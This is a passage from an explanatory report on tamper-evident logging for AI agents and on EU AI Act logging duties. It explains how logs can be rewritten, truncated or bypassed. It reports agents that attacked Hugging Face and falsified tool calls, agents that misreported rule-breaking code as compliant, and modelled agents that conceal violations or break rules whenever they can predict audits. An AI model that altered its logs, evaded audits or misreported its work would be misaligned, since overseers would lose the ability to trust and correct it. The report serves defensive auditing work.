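| 4 | €1,310 to account 6604 | 5032 | 6841 |

For the original second entry, 31 × 6132 + 4800 + 7741 = 202,633, so the fingerprint is the last four digits, 2633. If the employee changes only the account, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 8202 instead of the logged 2633. Replacing 2633 with 8202 moves the mismatch to entry 3. To hide the change, the employee has to replace every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end.

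A computer can do that almost instantly, and the new chain is consistent throughout, so an auditor who has only the log cannot detect the change. But if the firm's accountant received the number 5032 on the evening of the payments, a log that now ends in 6841 cannot be the log the firm had that evening.

The toy function would be useless in practice because entries are so easy to forge. A payment of €4,900 to account 7641 adds up to the same total as the original second entry, so it has the same fingerprint. There is no known shortcut for forging an entry that matches a SHA-256 fingerprint.

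### Cutting off the end

Deleting recent entries is even easier. If the employee removes entries 3 and 4, the log ends at 2633 and looks like a complete log from a day with less activity. Every remaining fingerprint is correct, because no fingerprint depends on later entries.

The accountant's copy of 5032 exposes this too, since no entry in the shortened log has that fingerprint. If the firm had last sent a fingerprint after entry 3, the accountant would have 3778, and the employee could delete entry 4 without anyone noticing. Somebody can therefore change new entries undetected until the firm sends its next fingerprint.

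Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions, eight spread through the log and the last two. The chain on its own revealed the change at every position except the final entry. The resulting 90% detection rate is a poor guide to how well a chain works, because a change at a random position would almost never fall on the last entry, but someone hiding what an agent has just done would choose that one. The simulated attacker must also have left the later fingerprints unchanged, because a chain alone cannot expose someone who recalculates them.

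A recorder can make recalculation harder by using a secret key to compute each fingerprint. After each entry, it derives a new key from the old one, which it then erases. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the noon key and cannot forge the morning's entries, though entries written after noon have no protection. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity, and the standard reference is a 1997 report by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee.

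### Merkle trees and signatures

Suppose the firm has a million entries and wants to prove to its bank that the first one belongs to the log. With a chain, the firm has to hand over every later entry so that the bank can repeat the calculation to the end. Even at 32 bytes per entry, that would be about 32 megabytes, and the bank would see everybody else's payments.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The recorder computes a fingerprint for each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint for each pair. It repeats this until one fingerprint remains, called the root. For four entries with fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

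*root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )*

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the firm hands over the entry, the fingerprint *d* and the fingerprint of the pair *a* and *b*. The bank computes *c* from the entry, combines it with *d*, combines the result with the pair's fingerprint and checks that it gets the root. This proof contains two fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, needs 20. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

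Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach adapted Merkle trees in 2009 to logs that keep growing. A short proof can show that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's tree, in the same order. An auditor who kept yesterday's root hash can therefore check, without reading any entries, that nobody has changed the ones logged by then.

A digital signature adds evidence of where the log came from. The recorder signs an entry or a fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the firm later denies having sent the fingerprint 5032 to its accountant, the signature is evidence against the denial. But whoever has the private key can rewrite the log and sign the new version, so a signature does not replace a fingerprint held elsewhere.

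The reader also needs to know who holds the signing key. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face began signing messages to one another on 13 July and posted their own public keys to the message board. Nothing on the board tied a key to a particular agent, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Designs from 2026

Integrity is one of five properties that Nian and colleagues require of an auditable agent. The other four require the record to show what the agent did, what happened around each action (such as retries and approvals), whether the agent broke a rule, and who was responsible. All four depend on integrity because an altered record can be wrong about any of these. But integrity can't make up for a missing field. If a log of payments doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't tell whether a person approved them, even if every entry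 is correctly chained.

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results. In the first, a scanner found 617 security flaws, 269 of them critical, in six well-known open-source agent projects. The researchers treat these flaws as indirect evidence that the projects would also be hard to audit.

Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs, then signs a record of the decision and chains it to earlier records. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds for the whole check, including a network round trip and a policy decision, so signing and chaining must account for only part of it. The experiment shows that an operator can produce signed records with little delay. It doesn't test whether those records expose tampering, because the 48 attacks were harmful tool calls and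 none was an attempt to alter the log.

The third covers cases where the logs are gone. Agents put a faint statistical signal into their choice of words, and a person with the right key can use it to tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, its score for naming agents was only 22–24%, though other methods scored no more than about 4%. An auditor might use such a result as a lead, but it is too weak to justify blaming an agent.

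**Agent Flight Recorder** is the design with the most direct tests of tampering. Each event has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources the agent had used, the versions of its code and who delegated the task. The recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It then combines each tree's root *M* with the result for the previous group:

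*R(t) = H( M(t) ‖ R(t − 1) )*

It sends *R* to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single company can secretly edit. If somebody deletes a whole group of events, the next group still points to the missing group.

With the trees in place, the verifier detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the test, including changes to the last entry. It still could not detect a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different readers, because each version is consistent on its own. The verifier detected all ten forks once it could compare them with the roots on the blockchain.

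In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging without any protection. The protection therefore added about 27 microseconds (own arithmetic), although they report the added time as about 48. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder has to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction after every group of events. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for plain logging. Most of the events were synthetic, and the five real coding runs they replayed contained only 38 events in total.

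The cost of storing the fingerprints depends on the ledger and on how often the recorder writes to it. The table shows the projected cost for 100,000 events, at one event a second, on Ethereum (a large public blockchain) and on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

| Events per lodged fingerprint | Time exposed to rewriting | Cheaper network | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
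| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices, so the dollar figures could change a great deal.

They also searched the logs for evidence. A plain text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the labelled fields returned only the relevant one. The improvement comes from the labels, which an operator could add without any cryptography.

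**Ojewale and colleagues (2026)** designed a log that Nian and colleagues describe as a chain of entries naming the person or system responsible and covering a model's life from initial training to monitoring after release. Its event types include the start of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the completion of a deployment. It could help an auditor find out who approved a model for use. It has no event types for an agent's tool calls, retries or subagents, so it could not show what the payment agent did with Brandt Timber's invoice.

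**Agent Audit Trail** (Sharif, 2026) is a proposed common format for agents' logs. Its latest revision, published on 19 August, is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Each record contains the SHA-256 fingerprint of the complete previous record. When a session ends, the recorder combines all these fingerprints into one session fingerprint, which operators should store in a separate system that only accepts additions. Signatures are optional, as are timestamps from an outside authority. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that an IETF draft of this type comes with no evaluation.

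The draft distinguishes records written before an action from those written afterwards. For high-risk systems, it requires a record of the authorisation decision before any payment and a second record of the result. The joinery firm would then have evidence that its agent had tried to pay someone even if the software crashed halfway through. However, the recorder itself labels a record as written beforehand. The draft forbids false labels, but the chain shows only the order of the records. To prove that an approval existed before the money moved, the firm would need to have lodged the record's fingerprint with someone else before the payment.

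### What an intact chain leaves open

**An entry can be false from the start, and a hash chain will preserve it.** If the false tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts had gone into a hash chain, every fingerprint would have matched. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could pass software tests only by cheating or by following a specification. The experimenters recorded all actions outside the agents' container. More than a fifth of the agents' reports described code that broke the specification as if it followed it, and only 30% clearly explained the conflict. A hash chain could have shown that those reports were unaltered, but the experimenters found the false claims because they had also recorded the actions.

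**An action can be missing.** The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* misses any action that bypasses it, and completeness is not one of the paper's stated goals. The chain can reveal a missing group of events, but not an event that the recorder left out before it computed the fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in secure hardware that can prove which program it is running, but they have not built this yet. An outsider could then check that the operator had not switched off or modified the recording software, though an agent might still find a route that the software does not cover.

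**An unaltered log may still not show what an agent did.** Sharif's format prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores their fingerprints instead, so an auditor needs to get the text from another system. If the operator has deleted that text, the log shows only that it existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the chain of thought, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

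Fingerprints are still useful for text that an auditor may not see until later. If a provider had deposited a fingerprint of the payment agent's raw reasoning on the day of the payment, an auditor who obtained the text months later could check whether it was the same text.

Fingerprints also protect privacy less well than they appear to. If an entry contains the last four digits of an account number, a person who knows the rest of the entry can compute the fingerprint for all 10,000 possibilities and see which matches. Sharif's draft states that nobody can reverse a fingerprint to recover the original data, which is true of a long, unpredictable document but not of an entry like this. Adding a secret random value to each entry before computing its fingerprint would prevent this kind of guessing.

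**Readers may see only the entries an operator selects.** In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the operator encrypts each event with a separate key and can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. This protects everyone whose data is in the other 997, but it also lets the operator choose three harmless events. An auditor should therefore choose the events, using the unencrypted part of the log, which lists each event's time and tool.

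**A legitimate deletion looks much like a suspicious one.** Privacy law sometimes requires an operator to erase a record, which would normally break the chain. Sharif's format replaces the record with a marker that gives the reason for the deletion and the original fingerprint, and software that checks the chain accepts the gap. An operator could delete embarrassing evidence the same way. The auditor could see the deletion but would have to ask for proof that somebody had requested it.

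### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can change old entries and recalculate the hash chain. If it can also read the recorder's private key, it can sign the altered log. An agent that controls the recording program can leave events out. The Hugging Face agents could edit the log files inside their own containers but not their separately stored transcripts.

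The agent's software should be able to send entries to the recorder but not to read the recorder's key, change its program or delete what it has stored. Sharif's draft lets agents keep their own logs at the two lowest of its five trust levels. Above those, it recommends a separate recorder, which can be a gateway in front of the agent, a program running beside it or an external monitoring system. A program running beside the agent may share a machine with it, so an agent that escapes from its container could reach the recorder too. A gateway on another machine is harder to reach.

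The draft is inconsistent about whose key should sign the log. A separate recorder is supposed to sign with its own key, but readers are supposed to check the log with the agent's public key. Software that followed both instructions would reject the recorder's valid signatures. Signing with the recorder's key is better, because an agent that holds the signing key can sign false entries.

The operator must also close any route that bypasses the recorder. If the joinery firm's agent can reach the bank directly, even a perfect recorder at the gateway will miss payments made that way. The firm can prevent this by having the bank accept payments only from the gateway. It also has to decide what happens when the recorder fails. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the agent continue if the blockchain is unavailable, which makes sense when events are still going into the local log. If the recorder itself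 stops, the gateway should refuse to send money until the recorder is running again.

### Who should hold the fingerprints

The holder should be someone who could not benefit from a changed log and whose systems the operator's administrators cannot enter. A second server at the joinery firm would fail this test if the same employee managed both. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the main options by whom an outsider would have to trust:

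| Where the fingerprint goes | What an outsider must trust |
|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the operator | The operator |
| To the other party, with the operator's signature | The operator's signing key |
| To a public log run by one organisation | That organisation |
| To a timestamping authority | That authority |
| To a public blockchain | That the network keeps running and its records stay fixed |

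For the joinery firm, an hourly message to its outside accountant would be enough. The message would contain the latest fingerprint, the number of entries and the time, and would reveal nothing else about the payments. The accountant should notice if a message is missing, because an operator that wants to rewrite an hour's entries could withhold the message and claim that the system was down.

Someone who holds fingerprints of a log cannot always tell that a second version exists. The firm could send its accountant fingerprints from one version and show the tax office another, and the two would discover this only by comparing what they had received. A public ledger makes the comparison automatic, which is the best argument for a blockchain. A blockchain is most useful when companies that never agreed on a referee end up in a dispute, for example over a task that one company's agent delegated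 to another's. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when the companies can agree on a referee beforehand, but they did not test either one against their own system.

### Whether more frequent audits would stop tampering

A tamper-evident log is also meant to discourage misconduct, because an agent or employee who expects an auditor to find the evidence has less reason to break the rules. *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this theoretically as an inspection game, in which an inspector checks only some cases and the other party decides whether to break a rule. The agent takes whichever action gives it the highest expected payoff. According to the summary in *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), the main result is that random audits deter such an agent only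 if it cannot learn before it acts whether an audit is coming.

A simplified calculation shows why auditing more often may not be enough. The numbers are invented and do not come from Gans and Holden's model. Suppose an agent gains 1 if it breaks a rule and escapes an audit, loses 10 if an audit catches it, and gets 0 if it obeys. It can also alter the log so that an audit finds nothing, but doing so lowers its payoff.

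| Share of actions audited | Break the rule openly | Break it and conceal, at a cost of 0.5 | Break it and conceal, at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.10 | 0.5 | −1 |

At an audit rate of 2%, the agent breaks the rule openly. At 10%, it does best by obeying if concealment lowers its utility by 2, but if the loss is only 0.5, it keeps breaking the rule and starts hiding it. The auditor finds no violations in either case, so a fall in the number found would not show whether the agent was obeying or hiding its violations. Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach increases the utility it loses by concealing a violation, and the extra audits are useful only once that loss is large enough.

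An agent that can tell which actions will be audited does not need to alter the log, because it can follow the rule during those actions and break it the rest of the time. Zhu and colleagues simulated 500 runs in which an agent received this information and the auditor checked about one run in five. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of runs, but the rate estimated from the audits was zero. They also prove that auditing more often cannot make the estimate reliable while the agent can predict the audits. The effect was much smaller in their experiments with a real model, GPT-4.1-mini. The model attempted violations 7.5 percentage points more often when it saw no audit notice, and only when it had been given a planted instruction to look for the notice. Vaguer instructions had no effect.

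Auditing after the fact gives no advance warning, provided that what to audit is also chosen after the action. The joinery firm could give the day's final fingerprint to its accountant, who would then pick entries at random and compare them with the bank's records. By then, if the agent or the firm changed an entry, the log would no longer match the accountant's fingerprint.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) applies similar theory to the July 2026 incident. In its model, agents that believe a check works have more reason to attack the evidence if they can reach it. Telling agents that nobody will detect cheating would remove that reason, but it would also remove a deterrent to cheating. The paper's preferred approach is to make agents think they are more likely to be caught. One method, which Gans had suggested in a newsletter on 8 August, is to plant false information that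 triggers an alarm when somebody uses it. An operator could similarly place a decoy log inside the agent's container and set an alarm for edits, since an honest agent would have no reason to edit it. The model treats the perceived chance of detection as a known constant, but in practice an operator would have to estimate it.

The theory above assumes that agents weigh gains against risks, but real models do not always do so. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a warning that someone would review the work deterred only one of the models in the registered experiment from cheating, but one sentence stating the rule ended the cheating in every model. The agents in that experiment could not tamper with their logs, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether more frequent audits would have led them to conceal more.

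## What the EU AI Act and official guidance require of logs

Under the EU's AI Act, only AI systems classed as high-risk will have to record events automatically. The companies that sell and use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and controlling borders. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in a product, such as a lift, that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

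The joinery firm's payment agent is not high-risk, because paying suppliers is on neither list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test of hacking skill, which is also on neither list. But if the joinery firm bought a system to rank job applicants, the Act's logging rules would apply to that system.

Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. The provider of a hiring system might be a small software company that pays to use a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic. "Vendor" is a clearer word for that company, since "provider" could also mean the company that supplies the model.

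### The current dates and wording

The logging duties apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through a package of amendments called the Omnibus. The Omnibus did not change Article 12's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 12*, a copy from before the Omnibus, has the same wording as the current version.

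Many commercial pages still give the old date, and some quote an earlier draft of the Act. Algolia's *Article 12*, for example, refers to Articles 29(4), 61 and 65(1), where the final text refers to Articles 26(5), 72 and 79(1). In the final Act, Article 61 covers consent to testing instead of monitoring a product after its sale. Checking these article numbers is a quick way to tell whether a page quotes the law or a draft.

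### What a high-risk system must record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to record events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has changed substantially
- the vendor's monitoring of the system after its sale
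- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

The Act does not list the fields that most systems must log, and aai-institute's engineering guide *Record-keeping* notes that it gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Vendors therefore have a lot of freedom. A hiring system could log each applicant's score and the model version but not the documents the model read. That might be enough to notice scores drifting over time, but not to find out why the system rejected a particular applicant. An authority could argue that such a log fails the first purpose because it hides possible discrimination, but the vendor could reply that the article names no such field.

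Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes systems that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Logs for these systems must record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An auditor could use the logs to identify who checked a match, but not to judge how carefully they checked it.

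The table compares the Act's main provisions on logs and incidents with the four properties of a usable record.

| Provision | Completeness | Integrity | Legibility | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, all high-risk systems | Events relevant to the three purposes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Article 12(3), remote biometric identification | Four minimum fields | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | People who verified the result |
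| Article 13, instructions for use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | How to collect, store and interpret the logs | Not mentioned |
| Articles 19 and 26(6), keeping logs | At least six months | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Article 73, serious incidents | Not mentioned | Limits changes to the AI system, but does not mention logs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The largest gap is log integrity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it does not mention logs, and the requirement does not cover an employee with a password. Article 12 does not expressly prohibit a log that its owner can edit, and it does not require a hash chain or a fingerprint of the log stored elsewhere.

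Where relevant, the Act requires the vendor's instructions to describe how a deployer can interpret the log entries, but it does not require the log itself to be legible. Such a description would help with unexplained codes, but less with a chain of thought that nobody can follow or that the model provider has encrypted. Article 12 also does not say whether the log must include a chain of thought.

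### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs its system generates, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep them with the records financial law already requires.

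Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. The joinery firm may have no logs to keep if the hiring system runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may have none if it runs on the firm's. Before buying the system, the firm should find out which events each side will have records of, because an applicant would probably complain to the firm first.

If the vendor rents its model from another company, that company may hold the most useful record, the only readable copy of the reasoning, and may delete it after about 30 days. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. That agreement could include access to raw reasoning after a complaint, but the article doesn't explicitly require this.

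Six months may also be too short. If an applicant complained seven months after a rejection, the vendor and the firm might both have deleted the log. They could defend the deletion only if six months was an appropriate period for a hiring system, and the Act doesn't set a specific period for hiring systems.

Article 21 lets national authorities request the logs that a vendor controls. Breaching the duties on logs can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company such as the joinery firm, the limit is the lower of the two.

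### Human oversight and incident reports

Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It doesn't expressly require the log to show that anyone did so. Suppose Okafor has to review every rejection before the firm sends it. A log that records only the final decision would look the same whether he read each application carefully or confirmed 60 rejections in a minute. If the log also recorded when he opened each application and when he confirmed the rejection, an auditor could at least tell these apart.

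Deployers must monitor high-risk systems and tell the vendor and the authorities about serious incidents. Under Article 73, the vendor must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for certain incidents that are widespread or disrupt critical infrastructure. The vendor must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

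This last rule protects important evidence, because investigators may need to run the same system again. METR's investigators could not do this with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the rule applies to the system and doesn't require the vendor to stop deleting logs automatically. The reporting period also starts only when the vendor becomes aware of the incident. A vendor that took 200 days to notice a fault could still report it on time, but a log kept for only six months would already have lost the first entries.

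Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents. The duty applies whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system, and the Omnibus dates for high-risk systems don't apply to it. Article 55 doesn't specify what the logs must contain or how long the provider must keep them.

### The unfinished logging standards

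Technical standards could supply much of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, and the EU has not yet cited one for logging.

According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out the general technical requirements for AI logs, while the European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to that standard and links logging to the Act.

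| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent step | Final draft by June 2026 | Sent out for comment on 28 May 2026 |
| Planned European publication | June 2027 | May 2027 |

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, labels the ISO text "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but the label alone doesn't establish that ISO has published it. The page still lists the European version as a final draft. If both European versions come out on schedule, companies will have about six months to apply them before the first high-risk duties begin. Until the European logging standard is published, a vendor that claims to follow it is following a draft that may change. A companion draft covers human oversight, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for comments on it.

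CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* would make several of the Act's vague duties easier to test. In it, traceability means that an authority or vendor can reconstruct enough from the logs to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This test is useful, but a hiring system could pass it even if its log didn't record who reviewed a rejection.

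The draft counts the absence of an expected change as an event. If a person was supposed to approve a rejection and did not, the log could have an entry for the missing approval. An auditor would then not have to guess whether the approval was never given or given but not recorded.

It would also require that, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the vendor arrange for the logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems that could be far longer than six months. But the vendor would make the assessment, and it might not foresee a harm that takes years to appear.

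The draft is less clear about whether financial losses count as harm. It defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts property damage only if it can lead to one of these. Economic interference with a fundamental right can qualify, but a vendor and an auditor could reasonably disagree about whether a single misdirected payment does.

CEN defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so the false tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts would count against a log's integrity even though nobody had edited the entries. Others use the word to mean only that a log hasn't been changed, so a company and its auditor should check which meaning their contract uses. The draft has a section on protecting logs. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* adds that the draft covers changes in a system's users and surroundings as well as in its data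 and performance.

**The ISO draft**, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), deals more with when software should create an entry. It groups the triggers under ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. They include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks and signs that a model's behaviour has drifted. The draft also has sections on access for outside parties and on monitoring the logging software itself for faults. Such monitoring could expose gaps like the one in Copilot's log.

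The triggers suit a system that receives a request and returns a result. Their headings don't mention tool calls or one agent handing work to another, although a company could record some of these as requests and outcomes. According to the draft standard, developers often can't know what is important to log until a system is running, and what is important may change later. The draft also includes a warning that logging uses resources and can slow a system down. A company following the standard would therefore still have to decide how much of an agent's work to record.

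### What the Singapore Consensus adds for agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), deals with agents directly. In its companion report on managing their risks, auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The report divides the work as follows:

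| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logging for inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning |
| Agent developer | Give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them |
| Deployer | Adapt the logging to the agent's work, protect the logs and make changes detectable |
| Deployer | Set up alerts and use the logs to respond to incidents |
| Whoever runs the coordinating software | Keep the records consistent across agents and organisations |

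This describes what an auditor needs better than Article 12 does. It explicitly includes tool calls, and the reasoning it calls for covers the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. With these records, an auditor could have investigated whether the joinery firm's agent had considered calling Brandt Timber before it paid the new account. But a developer that rents its model can only partly fulfil this duty without the model provider's help.

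Bengio and colleagues treat legibility as a separate principle. They ask developers to combine plans, tool calls and signs of compliance into an explanation that a reviewer can understand, rather than a list of actions. That would save time, but an auditor would still need to check the explanation against the original entries.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording, but it doesn't mention tamper evidence or require enough detail to reconstruct every decision. The Act therefore supports only part of the companion report's further claim that regulators and standards bodies agree on a baseline of automatic, tamper-evident logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That baseline is closer to a reasonable recommendation than to current EU law.

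In 2026, several national cybersecurity agencies jointly issued guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Bengio and colleagues, it emphasises unexpected behaviour and failures that spread from one agent to another. Such failures are a strong reason to link agents' logs, because the error an auditor notices may have begun in a different agent. The companion report uses the guidance as one of several sources for its list of hazards, which includes agents whose actions nobody records. China's national computer emergency response centre has called for a "complete operational log audit mechanism" for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

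### Which documents bind anyone

The AI Act will apply to vendors and deployers of high-risk systems from the dates above. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to organisations that handle personal data within its scope, whether or not their AI systems are high-risk.

The two logging standards will be voluntary even after publication, although the presumption of conformity will give companies good reason to follow the European one. The Singapore Consensus is not binding either, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". They call the companion report's findings exploratory. The joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies is also advisory.

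A customer can make any of these documents binding by putting it in a contract. For example, the joinery firm could require its vendor to log every tool call, even for a payment agent that the Act doesn't cover. Listing the required log fields would be wise, since a promise to follow "good practice on auditability" would be hard to enforce.

### The conflict with privacy

An agent's log can contain more personal data than the task needed. A hiring system's log may include applicants' names, addresses, employment histories and scores, and the names of staff who reviewed them. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

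The AI Act gives the joinery firm a reason to keep the required entries for six months, but not to keep every copy of every application in a debugging log. Articles 19 and 26(6) also allow other law, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. The duty to keep logs therefore doesn't always take priority, and an organisation has to be able to justify both what it keeps and what it deletes.

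A US court case shows how difficult this can become. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. OpenAI normally removed a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

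OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people unconnected to the case. The company said the order covered its consumer versions of ChatGPT and many users of its API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve logs deleted from 26 September onwards, with some exceptions, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case.

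The dispute then moved from keeping logs to reading them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, with details that identified users removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of the chats were irrelevant, but Stein upheld this order in January 2026.

The first order protected evidence that neither side could have recovered later, and nobody could tell in advance which deleted chats would matter. But it also meant that OpenAI kept the private conversations of a vast number of people for several months, and it could not preserve chats that OpenAI had deleted before May 2025.

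Under the GDPR, an organisation can use a legal obligation as its lawful reason for processing personal data only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state. A US court order doesn't meet that condition by itself, so a company would need another lawful reason to keep a European user's data.

Removing names made sense in the copyright case, where the question was what ChatGPT had written, not who had received it. It works less well when an auditor needs to find out why a hiring system rejected a particular person. The firm can instead replace names with codes and store the key separately, under stricter access rules. The log would still contain personal data, but fewer people could connect an entry with an applicant. The firm could also delete the full text sooner than the times, tool calls and approvals, as long as it first considered which complaints would need the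 text.

After an incident, the firm usually needs to preserve much less than OpenAI did. It can suspend deletion only for the agents, dates and accounts involved. The firm has to act quickly, and its first selection should be broad, because investigators often learn only later which agents took part.

### Logs that were never there

Many organisations find out what they logged only after something has gone wrong. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (July 2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes her work on incidents involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Clients have repeatedly taken three days to answer a request for logs, and then reported that they could not find them or had never stored them. Some believed they were recording events that their systems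 were not set to record.

Wityak's account comes from one company that sells incident response, and she doesn't say how many cases it covers. Organisations with good logs may be less likely to need her help. But her description fits the gap in Copilot's audit log.

According to Wityak, the first evidence to disappear is usually the firewall's record of connections to AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That record is often the clearest sign of what data left the organisation and when. It is independent of the AI tool, like the network alert that led AISI to its agents. Because a firewall handles so much traffic, an organisation may overwrite its log quickly to save space. The organisation should keep records longer for connections to AI services and for any machine that runs an agent.

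Evidence on the employee's computer can disappear even faster. Some of it may exist only in memory, and anything the employee does after the incident may overwrite it. Wityak therefore secures that computer first and preserves any logs of the user's actions before newer entries replace them.

Missing logs can also hurt an organisation when a regulator investigates. Under the GDPR, the regulator will ask whether the organisation took measures appropriate to the risk, and Wityak does not expect regulators to accept bad luck as an explanation. She has seen clients document the need for a control and then fail to introduce it, which affected both the regulator's decision and their insurance cover. She advises organisations that postpone a control to record why, what they are doing in the meantime and when they will review the decision.
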